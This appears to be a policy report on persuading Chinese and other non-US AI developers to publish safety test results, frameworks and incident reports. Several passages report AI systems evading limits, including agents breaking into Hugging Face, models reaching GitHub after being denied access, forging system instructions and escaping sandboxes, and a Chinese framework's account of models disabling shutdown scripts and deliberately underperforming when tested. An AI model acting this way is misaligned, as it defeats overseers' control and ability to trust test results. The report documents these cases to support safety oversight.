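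No one has shown that a company withheld a report for these reasons, but they are plausible, and trust has been declining. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless.

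A Chinese developer may also have to consider its own government. In July, officials in Beijing were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, and an alarming test result could make a model an obvious candidate for such limits.

#### Weak demand from customers and the press

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says outside pressure spreads good practice among American companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits mention safety partly because they think Anthropic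 wants to hear it.

There is little sign of similar pressure on Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved to models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they are cheaper. Some customers prefer models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

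This could change, because a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad. A foreign bank or hospital could ask for test results before signing a contract, though it is unclear whether many would pay more for a model that came with them.

#### Few invitations to join

The first official request for safety policies, in 2023, went only to American companies and Google DeepMind. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which three of them now use to look for Chinese copying. Chinese developers might feel unwelcome as a result.

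Yet invitations alone have not produced much, including from Mistral, which has had many. Three Chinese companies accepted the Seoul commitments, but none had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reviewed their record in 2025. DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge of December 2024 but was missing from a second round in July 2025, which also had Chinese organisers. However, signing a finished text is different from helping to write it, and Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes Beijing as wanting an equal role in setting the standards.

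### The objection that safety protects American dominance

Chinese state media made that point loudly in September 2026. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then having companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supported continued restrictions on chip sales to China and measures against distillation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

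Two days later China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It accused the Americans of wanting to slow China's advance, win favorable policies at home and keep investors excited. Global Times, another state-run paper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its reporters noted in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the same companies were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

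The critics have a point, because Amodei put agreement among democracies ahead of agreement with China and wanted the United States to slow down without losing its lead. In May Anthropic had argued that talks with China on safety were most likely to succeed if America defended its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked WYSO's reporters what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was also limiting China's access to computing power, a question that is hard to answer under Amodei's proposal.

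American companies have also set a poor example. Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the wider retreat as a "moving goalpost". One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A Chinese executive could fairly ask why anyone should publish promises that companies rewrite when competition gets harder. The best answer is that outsiders noticed the rewriting because the promises were public. That is a decent argument for publishing, though it gives no reason to trust American companies.

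Still, a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. China's own officials describe many of the same dangers. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. On the day of the China Daily editorial, an official standards body warned in a new framework that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. A day later the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.

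The objection also applies more to a slowdown than to reporting. DeepSeek could publish its test results without delaying a model, giving up chips or endorsing anything Amodei wrote. Anyone asking for the results would be wise to keep the request separate from export controls.

If anything, complaints about exclusion are a reason to write the rules together. The China Daily editorial itself urged the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, offered "constructive and professional" discussions, according to Reuters' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026). In Shanghai, several people told Graylin without prompting that they would support an international standard for safety testing, along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear power.

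American sceptics have the opposite fear, that cooperating on "safety" would make Chinese censorship look respectable and that Beijing would gain concessions while giving up little. Graylin thinks they are right about Beijing's motives, but would still accept an arrangement that improves on the present one and gives outsiders something new to verify. Reports on biological weapons and cyberattacks could meet both conditions without any agreement about political speech.

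### What each cause would need

Some of these causes are outside a company's control, so asking it to publish would not be enough. The table lists a possible type of remedy for each cause and who would have to provide it.

| Cause | Kind of remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety treated as compliance | A rule or official standard that calls for public reporting on severe risks | The home government |
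| Too little computing power and staff | Shared tests, outside testers and computing time set aside for safety work | Research institutes, governments and funders |
| Open-weight release | A framework built around testing before release, staged access and clear grounds for withholding weights | Developers, with help from outside testers |
| Belief that a follower adds no new risk | Reporting duties that start at a set level of capability, whatever a company's rank | Those who write commitments and codes |
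| Secrecy and fear of sanctions | Agreed limits on sensitive detail, and assurances that honest reporting will not itself lead to sanctions | The US and home governments |
| Weak demand | Test results as a condition of contracts or investment, and regular press comparisons | Customers, investors and journalists |
| Few invitations | Direct requests, and a part in drafting the text | Summit hosts and industry bodies |

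## Deciding which companies to ask and what to ask for

Anyone trying to widen safety reporting has to decide which developers to approach and how much to ask of each, and the two decisions depend on each other. It is reasonable to ask for outside testing and a full safety framework from a company whose model rivals the leading ones, but that is too much to ask of a start-up three years behind.

### Selecting by training compute

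The usual way to identify frontier developers is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that lawmakers like this measure because fairly authoritative methods exist for calculating it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and data centre operators may be able to verify it.

But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some figures about the training of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. A cut-off at 10^26 would miss all of those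 models. Anthropic had already told the AI writer Ethan Mollick in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, but one reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26. If so, the cut-off would still cover Anthropic, because one model above it is enough. It would miss a developer that has no such model. Chinese labs are short of chips but can reuse efficient methods that American labs have already proved, so some of them could come close to the leaders without crossing the cut-off.

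A training compute threshold lower than 10^26 FLOPs would help. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish added that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

Even a low training-compute threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses to answer questions after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute on each answer. Most companies also keep their compute figures secret, and outside estimates for Claude were too high. Compute is still useful for identifying a large model before its release, when nobody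 outside the company can test it.

### Selecting by measured capability

The more direct approach is to ask every developer whose models perform well enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, or standard tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States, so the best Chinese models would qualify. Outsiders can also run the benchmarks on an open-weight model without its developer's permission, which helps when the developer publishes nothing.

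Their choice of score matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, with lower scores being better. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on this measure but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of finished models' capabilities, while o3 scored 149. Anyone selecting by loss would have asked about GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different data and the index results came from different test settings, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to dismiss.

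Finished models are also becoming difficult to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This is a bigger problem for ranking the leading companies than for recognising a company some months behind them.

General benchmarks can also miss models that are dangerous in only one area. A model trained mainly on biological data might do badly at law and history and still be a serious concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding separate thresholds for specific risks, and a request for safety reports should include them too.

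### Selecting by users or by volunteers

The number of users or downloads shows how many people a failure could reach, but it is a poor measure of severe risk, because one malicious user may be enough to cause severe harm. It also comes too late for open-weight models, because a high count means that many copies have already been distributed. The counts are also unreliable, since a hosting company might serve millions of customers from one download and an automated system might download the same file every night.

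Selecting companies by size has a similar fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses DeepSeek as its example of a small company that a size threshold could miss.

Self-selection, where a campaign asks only companies that have already signed a commitment, takes the least work but favours the companies that need the least persuading. A campaign limited to the Seoul signatories would leave out Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Z.ai and Mistral also show that signing doesn't prove a company is making an effort.

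| Basis for selection | Wrongly includes | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models that turned out weak | Efficient models, and models that improve by using more compute per answer |
| Measured capability | Companies whose models do well on tests but pose little danger | Unreleased models, and narrow models with one dangerous ability |
| Users or downloads | Popular models with modest abilities | New or restricted models that few people use yet |
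| Self-selection | Companies that sign and do nothing | Capable companies that never volunteer |

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no agreement among researchers about compute thresholds, but discussed combining them with test results. For voluntary requests, capability should come first. A sensible rule would be to approach any developer whose model is less than a year behind the leaders or scores high on a test for a particular danger. Those making the requests can then use compute to flag models still in training, and downloads to help decide whom to approach first. Contacting a company by mistake does little harm, because it can reply that its models are too weak and attach the scores.

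### A ladder of requests

A company that has published nothing is unlikely to begin with a 40-page framework. The table lists requests from least to most demanding, and each is useful even if the company does not go on to the next. The estimates of effort are rough judgements.

| Request | Cost to the company | Benefit | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named contact | A few hours a month | Researchers and governments know whom to warn about a dangerous flaw | Personal details, if someone reads the published address |
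| Test results with each release | Days of work for standard benchmarks, months for trials with people | Customers and governments can compare models before relying on them | Hazardous questions and answers, and working methods for defeating safeguards |
| A safety framework | Weeks or months of senior staff time, and less freedom afterwards | Readers know in advance which results should stop a release | Security arrangements that would help a thief |
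| Outside testing | Staff time, access to the model and some loss of secrecy | Someone other than the developer has examined the evidence | Trade secrets and hazardous details, if the tester can say that something is missing |
| Incident reports | Permanent monitoring, embarrassment and possible lawsuits | Others learn about dangers that no test predicted | Victims' identities, and flaws that nobody has fixed yet |

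The amount of work needed to meet the second request varies the most. A developer can run a multiple-choice biology test automatically. A trial with novices needs participants, supervisors and a safe substitute for the real task, such as the simulated biological attack that the Frontier Model Forum describes. An initial request should be limited to the automatic tests, but companies should have to report the exact model version, the date, the tools the model had, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. Without those details, a low score could just mean that the model was poorly tested.

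Test results come before the framework on this ladder, unlike in the Seoul commitments, because a small team can produce scores within days. However, a company without thresholds can call any score acceptable, so the framework should follow soon after.

A request for a safety framework should also list what the framework needs to contain. METR compared the 12 published frameworks against nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for halting development. G42's contained all nine, Naver's five and Cohere's four. Neither Naver's nor Cohere's had capability thresholds. A company could therefore publish a "safety framework" without saying which test results it would consider concerning.

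A request should also leave some things out. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists the location, ownership and energy source of the computing clusters a developer uses. A Chinese company worried about export controls would probably stop reading a request that asked for these. The same list includes how many weeks the testers will have, which is harmless to publish and more useful to most readers.

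#### What outside testing involves

Outside testing can mean lending a model to an institute for a week or opening the company's internal records. The second kind is rare, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. It dealt with how fast Anthropic was improving its models rather than with weapons. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies have given it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research.

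Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic could redact material, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was redacted. That right made the arrangement worthwhile for readers, and other companies could copy it. A developer in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi could withhold details of its chip suppliers and training methods, and readers would still know whether the tester's conclusions depended heavily on information they couldn't see.

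In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to go further and place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It would be foolish to open negotiations with a new company by asking for the same arrangement.

The risk with any staged approach is that companies complete only the first stage and advertise it. Agreeing on dates for the next stage would help. The most capable developers should also start at a later stage, by providing both test results and a framework.

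### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy that less advanced companies can adapt. A developer that follows it runs only cheap tests while its models are weak and moves to expensive ones when the models improve. The template covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

A model stays in the lower tier while it meets three conditions:

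- it scores below the general capability threshold, a set of limits on ordinary benchmarks;
- it scores below the pre-hazard thresholds, a set of limits on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research;
- the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The template leaves the limits for the developer to fill in and gives the scores of well-known models as reference points. The pre-hazard limits should be well below the scores of both human experts and those models. A developer in the lower tier publishes its scores with each release and consults an outside auditor every three to six months. It also forecasts how much more training compute would push its models over a limit.

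#### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Heron AI, sets its limits a little below the template's reference scores. Heron's numbers are invented.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reference score | Heron's limit | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 28.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 25% | 11% | 16% |
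| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 70% | 55% | 66% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 91.0% (GPT-4o) | 85% | 72% | 81% |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory procedures | 57.4% (GPT-4o), 79% (human expert) | 50% | 44% | **52%** |
| BioLP-bench | Mistakes in laboratory procedures | 20% (GPT-4o), 38.4% (average expert) | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| eyeballvul | Finding flaws in real software | 13.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 10% | 5% | 8% |
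| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 24% | 35% |

The first four rows make up the general capability threshold, and the last four make up the pre-hazard thresholds. Heron 1 took 10^24 operations to train and is below every limit, so Heron publishes the model's scores and releases it.

Heron next forecasts whether Heron 2 will cross the limit. Its earlier models gained about four points on ProtocolQA each time the company doubled its compute. Heron 1 is six points below the limit, so a model should reach it after one and a half doublings, or about 2.8 times the compute. Heron plans to use three times as much for Heron 2. It therefore knows before training that the new model will probably cross the limit, and can warn its chief executive and book testers.

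Heron 2 scores 52% on ProtocolQA, which crosses the limit for that test. It is below the other seven limits, but crossing one is enough to trigger the upper tier, which takes effect immediately. Heron tells its chief executive, staff and auditor.

Heron must now run a full capability evaluation. Its testers look for tasks that any dangerous model could do, and try hard to get Heron 2 to do them. They assume an attacker has the weights and can fine-tune the model for harm. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out. If Heron cannot rule one out, it adds the safeguards its policy requires or halts. It also halts further development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough. Once the committee has approved the report and Heron 2 is on sale, Heron has two weeks to publish the report with sensitive details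 removed.

A company has to repeat the full evaluation when a new model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better training methods. Suppose Heron evaluates Heron 2 in January, then trains Heron 3 with twice the raw compute and methods that are twice as efficient. Heron 3 has four times the effective compute of Heron 2, so it needs a full evaluation even though raw compute only doubled. If the methods were only 1.5 times as efficient, the multiple would be three, and Heron could wait until July.

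The six-month limit matters because developers can improve a model a good deal after its main training run, and because they calculate effective compute themselves, without an agreed method.

Companies whose models trail others' can sometimes do less testing of their own. Such a company can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability because a generally stronger model lacks it too, but only if someone has already tested the stronger model and reported reassuring results.

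#### Who has outgrown the lower tier

The template's reference scores date from 2024, and its lower tier is for models behind the early-2024 frontier. Moonshot and Z.ai are clearly above that tier, since their 2026 models are comparable to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which are generations newer than GPT-4o. DeepSeek and Alibaba almost certainly are too, as both ranked high enough to enter the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral probably is, although its inclusion is weaker evidence because the index reserved at least one place for Europe. Naver, Samsung, Cohere, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute could determine which tier applies to their own models by running the eight benchmarks.

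The 2024 scores should stay in place, because newer ones would let these companies back into the lower tier. By August 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had concluded that their models might have reached the biological danger level, and had added safeguards as a precaution. A Chinese model six or seven months behind in December 2026 is at roughly the American level of May or June 2026, well after those decisions. General ability is an imperfect guide to biological ability, but a developer at that level should report a biological test, however far ahead the leaders have moved.

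### The second template

METR's other template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is for companies already at or near the frontier. It draws mainly on the EU Code of Practice and adds harmful manipulation to the risks covered. The template gives measurable examples where many published frameworks are vague. For cyberattacks, for instance, the level of concern is a model that succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It also describes outside assessments and sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents based on their severity.

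METR published an earlier *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* in English, French and Chinese. It applies to models comparable with the leading ones from the top five to 15 AI companies, a range that includes several developers outside the United States. However, it follows a draft of the EU code, and the August 2025 update lists no French or Chinese edition, so anyone taking the template to a company in Beijing or Paris should translate the update first.

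Both templates are free to copy. In *Published company policies*, METR describes them as illustrations rather than recommendations and offers to talk with developers who are considering a policy. Those conversations may be more useful than the templates, because choosing the numbers is the hard part.

### What a report on an open-weight model must add

Many companies outside the United States release their weights, and an ordinary system card leaves out much of what matters for such a model. The biggest omission is a test with the safeguards removed, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Suppose a model refuses 85 of 100 dangerous virology questions and gets eight of the others right. After fine-tuning, it refuses none and gets 64 right. A card that reports 8% understates how much the model could help an attacker, who would use the fine-tuned version.

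The report should therefore give both figures, along with how much time, data and computing power the testers used to remove the refusals. The company should offer the fine-tuning recipe to government testers rather than publish it, since publishing it would save an attacker the work.

It should also cover each size and version on offer, or explain why the flagship's results apply to the others. Safeguards that exist only on the company's servers, such as filters and account checks, shouldn't count in the model's favour. Removing hazardous chemistry and biology from the training data should count, because people who download the model can't simply switch that off.

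Developers often argue that releasing a model's weights adds little risk because similar weights are already available. The comparison is fair, and METR's second template uses a version of it by relaxing the protection of unreleased weights for models weaker than an existing open one. But if every company repeats the argument, ten releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a large increase in risk that no single report would show. A fixed limit prevents this, such as the second template's rule that a developer does not release the weights of any model that could give non-experts serious help with mass-casualty chemical or biological weapons.

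The developer has to publish all of this before it releases the weights. Testing should continue after the release, because new fine-tuning methods can bring out abilities that the first tests missed. If later tests find such abilities, the developer can warn the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

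## Working with Chinese developers and regulators

Chinese developers already test their models, sign safety pledges and send information to regulators, but little of this information reaches the public. So outsiders can often ask a developer for information it already has. Such a request ought to be easier to grant than a demand for new safety work, except that officials also have a say in what companies disclose.

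### The Chinese industry commitments

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. CAICT, a state-linked institute that also tests models, announced the commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the text with the Seoul commitments and finds the wording so similar that Seoul was probably the direct model.

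| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | 17 Chinese companies in December 2024, and five new ones in July 2025 |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Assess safety before release and keep testing throughout the model's life |
| Thresholds | State the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable | None |
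| Dangerous results | Bring the risk below the threshold, or do not develop or deploy the model | Manage vulnerabilities and other risks, and fix them promptly |
| Organisation | Assign people and resources | Set up internal structures for safety |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework, with exceptions for secrets and hazards | Be open about what models can and cannot do, with no framework to publish |
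| Open-weight models | No separate clause | Take suitable safety measures for open-source projects |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights | Protect data and critical infrastructure more broadly |

Suppose a signatory finds that its new model can plan an attack on a power grid. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have said whether such a result is intolerable, and if it is, the company must reduce the risk or hold the model back. Under the Chinese commitments, the company should have run the test and should fix what it can, but it could then release the model without clearly breaking a promise.

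DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. If so, the company kept its promise to test but did not tell the public what it found.

Singer suggests that the Chinese text has no red lines because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after a crackdown on technology companies that had lasting effects. Singer also reports that the people behind the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the 2024 summit. Z.ai was the only one to sign at the summit, so a lack of invitations can't fully explain why the others didn't.

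The commitments changed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Signatories now promise to strengthen the assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies signed for the first time, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories.

The China AI Safety and Development Association convened that session. It calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself, so it was poorly placed to check whether the signatories kept their commitments.

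### Where the safety information goes

Since August 2023, a company in China has had to register a public generative AI service with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 details these requirements in 31 categories of risk and sets numerical limits for some tests.

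China's rules are stricter than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because officials can stop a launch, while signatories to a voluntary pledge only have to satisfy themselves. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Chinese rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. The company also submits its evidence to the regulator, not to its customers.

#### Incident reports

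Chinese national measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that nobody has to tell the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule on public disclosure either.

The countries differ more in what people do when no rule applies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face told the public first, and then OpenAI did. Colville thinks disclosure by either the affected company or the developer is less reliable in China, where information about emergencies has become scarcer under Xi Jinping.

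A major accident could make this worse. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing might respond as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off rather than sharing what had happened. Her prediction rests on one precedent, but it is a good reason to agree on a form of public report before anyone needs it.

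Chinese companies could base public incident reports on an existing domestic format. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines for AI emergencies with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. A company could publish the type, severity and date of each incident, along with what it fixed, and keep the technical details for the authorities. The guidelines are mostly about handling emergencies inside the company and the state, but a Chinese company that used their categories would not have to adopt a foreign form.

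#### Z.ai's list of software flaws

Z.ai built a public list of software flaws its GLM-5.3 model found. It later removed the list, and it now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules control how companies and researchers disclose such flaws, and Colville takes the change as a sign that officials can close a disclosure channel even when a company wants to use it.

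There is a good reason to control these lists: publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. That justification doesn't fit this case very well, because Z.ai said it had listed only flaws that were already public. Whatever the reason, outsiders lost a convenient record of what GLM-5.3 could do. A state database may contain the same flaws, but it could replace that record only if readers knew which ones the model had found.

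Future requests should separate the details of each flaw from the totals. Z.ai could send the details to the state database and publish only how many flaws the model found, how serious they were and how much human help it needed. Readers could judge the model's danger better from those figures than from the list, and attackers could not use them.

#### CAICT's tests

A state institute can learn a lot about models by testing them. CAICT tested 15 coding models, including nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. In one set of tests, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards.

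CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but it did not name the models in most of the results it reported.

Even specialists can miss these results. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding wrote that CAICT's benchmark seemed to be shrinking. The first version, in April 2024, had covered topics such as power-seeking by models, but an update a year later appeared to cover only hallucinations, or made-up answers. Ding later withdrew the criticism after finding coding tests he had overlooked.

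For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. A company that takes part could publish its own full result, including the model's name and version, without running any new tests. A certificate alone would not show whether the model passed narrowly or comfortably. Companies with bad results would be less willing to publish them.

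The tests also have gaps. CAICT's November 2025 safety report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even though the institute's president had stressed their importance. The report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the institute thought it unlikely in the near term.

#### What companies admit in technical papers

Chinese developers disclose more in their models' technical papers than their lack of safety frameworks would suggest. Colville searched the 2026 papers for reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. DeepSeek disclosed the most, reporting that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.

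Z.ai and Xiaomi described models that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems in early training, but didn't mention any tendency to leave the sandbox. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in a badly configured sandbox in August, the model went straight to GitHub.

None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming another company's systems. That might be because no such incident happened, or because the companies left it out. As Colville says, technical papers are a poor substitute for incident reports because each company decides what to include.

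DeepSeek's engineers have already disclosed some embarrassing model behaviour in a paper, which they write anyway. Asking them to add two pages on hacking and biology to the next paper may work better than asking the company's lawyers for a policy.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released its latest guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on September 14, 2026, under the direction of the cyberspace regulator. The framework sorts risks into those within the technology, those from its use and those from its wider effects on society, and recommends technical and management measures for each.

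One of the five principles of China's framework is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. A box on unintended behaviour describes reports of models that ignored an instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could carry on. Other models recognised they were in a test and deliberately performed worse. The box also covers models that broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their test scores, as American models had done that summer. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the framework recognises that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power.

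So a Chinese company can't easily dismiss these dangers as an American obsession. The framework even says that outsiders find it hard to audit the safeguards of closed models, a problem that safety reporting is meant to solve. It also warns that users may remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer can't repair every copy.

The grading system is less helpful. It grades risk by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it, so an agent that controls a chemical plant is a higher risk than the same agent sorting one office's email. This makes sense for a regulator deciding which services to inspect, but where and how widely people will use a model may be unknown on the day a developer releases its weights. A threshold in the Seoul sense applies to the model itself, so a company can test for it before anyone downloads a copy.

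The framework imposes no legal duties, including any duty to publish. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* describes it as technical guidance with no deadline for compliance. It has some indirect force because the cyberspace regulator draws on its risk categories when assessing and registering services, and an agent that can use tools on its own faces a tougher review than a program that only writes text. That could push companies to test for loss of control, but the results would stay with the regulator.

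The Carnegie Endowment thought an earlier version of the guidance, version 2.0, might become a foundation for later policy, and noted that Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. Companies that help write the guidance could also propose a line about publishing results.

### The Shanghai framework

The best Chinese template for a safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, published in July 2025. They intended other developers to adopt it. It has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that approaches it needs stronger protection and more oversight. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release.

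One of the framework's red lines for biology is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful agents. The framework pairs this red line with specific tests, including WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures laboratory skills. It also sets thresholds for hacking and loss of control. The framework, written in Chinese by a Chinese institution, thus covers the main omission from the industry commitments.

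The laboratory also publishes results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 named models, eight Chinese and five American. The Chinese ones came from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. The February 2026 edition covers five areas:

- hacking;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception;
- uncontrolled AI research;
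- self-replication.

The researchers tested the models' hacking with security puzzles, in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text, and then with more realistic attacks in 32 simulated environments. On the puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

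Those findings are already old, because the researchers stopped adding models on January 31, months before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out, and did not update the biology and chemistry tests from the first edition. DeepSeek is missing from the list of tested models. An institute that tests a model after its release also can't use a bad result to delay the release.

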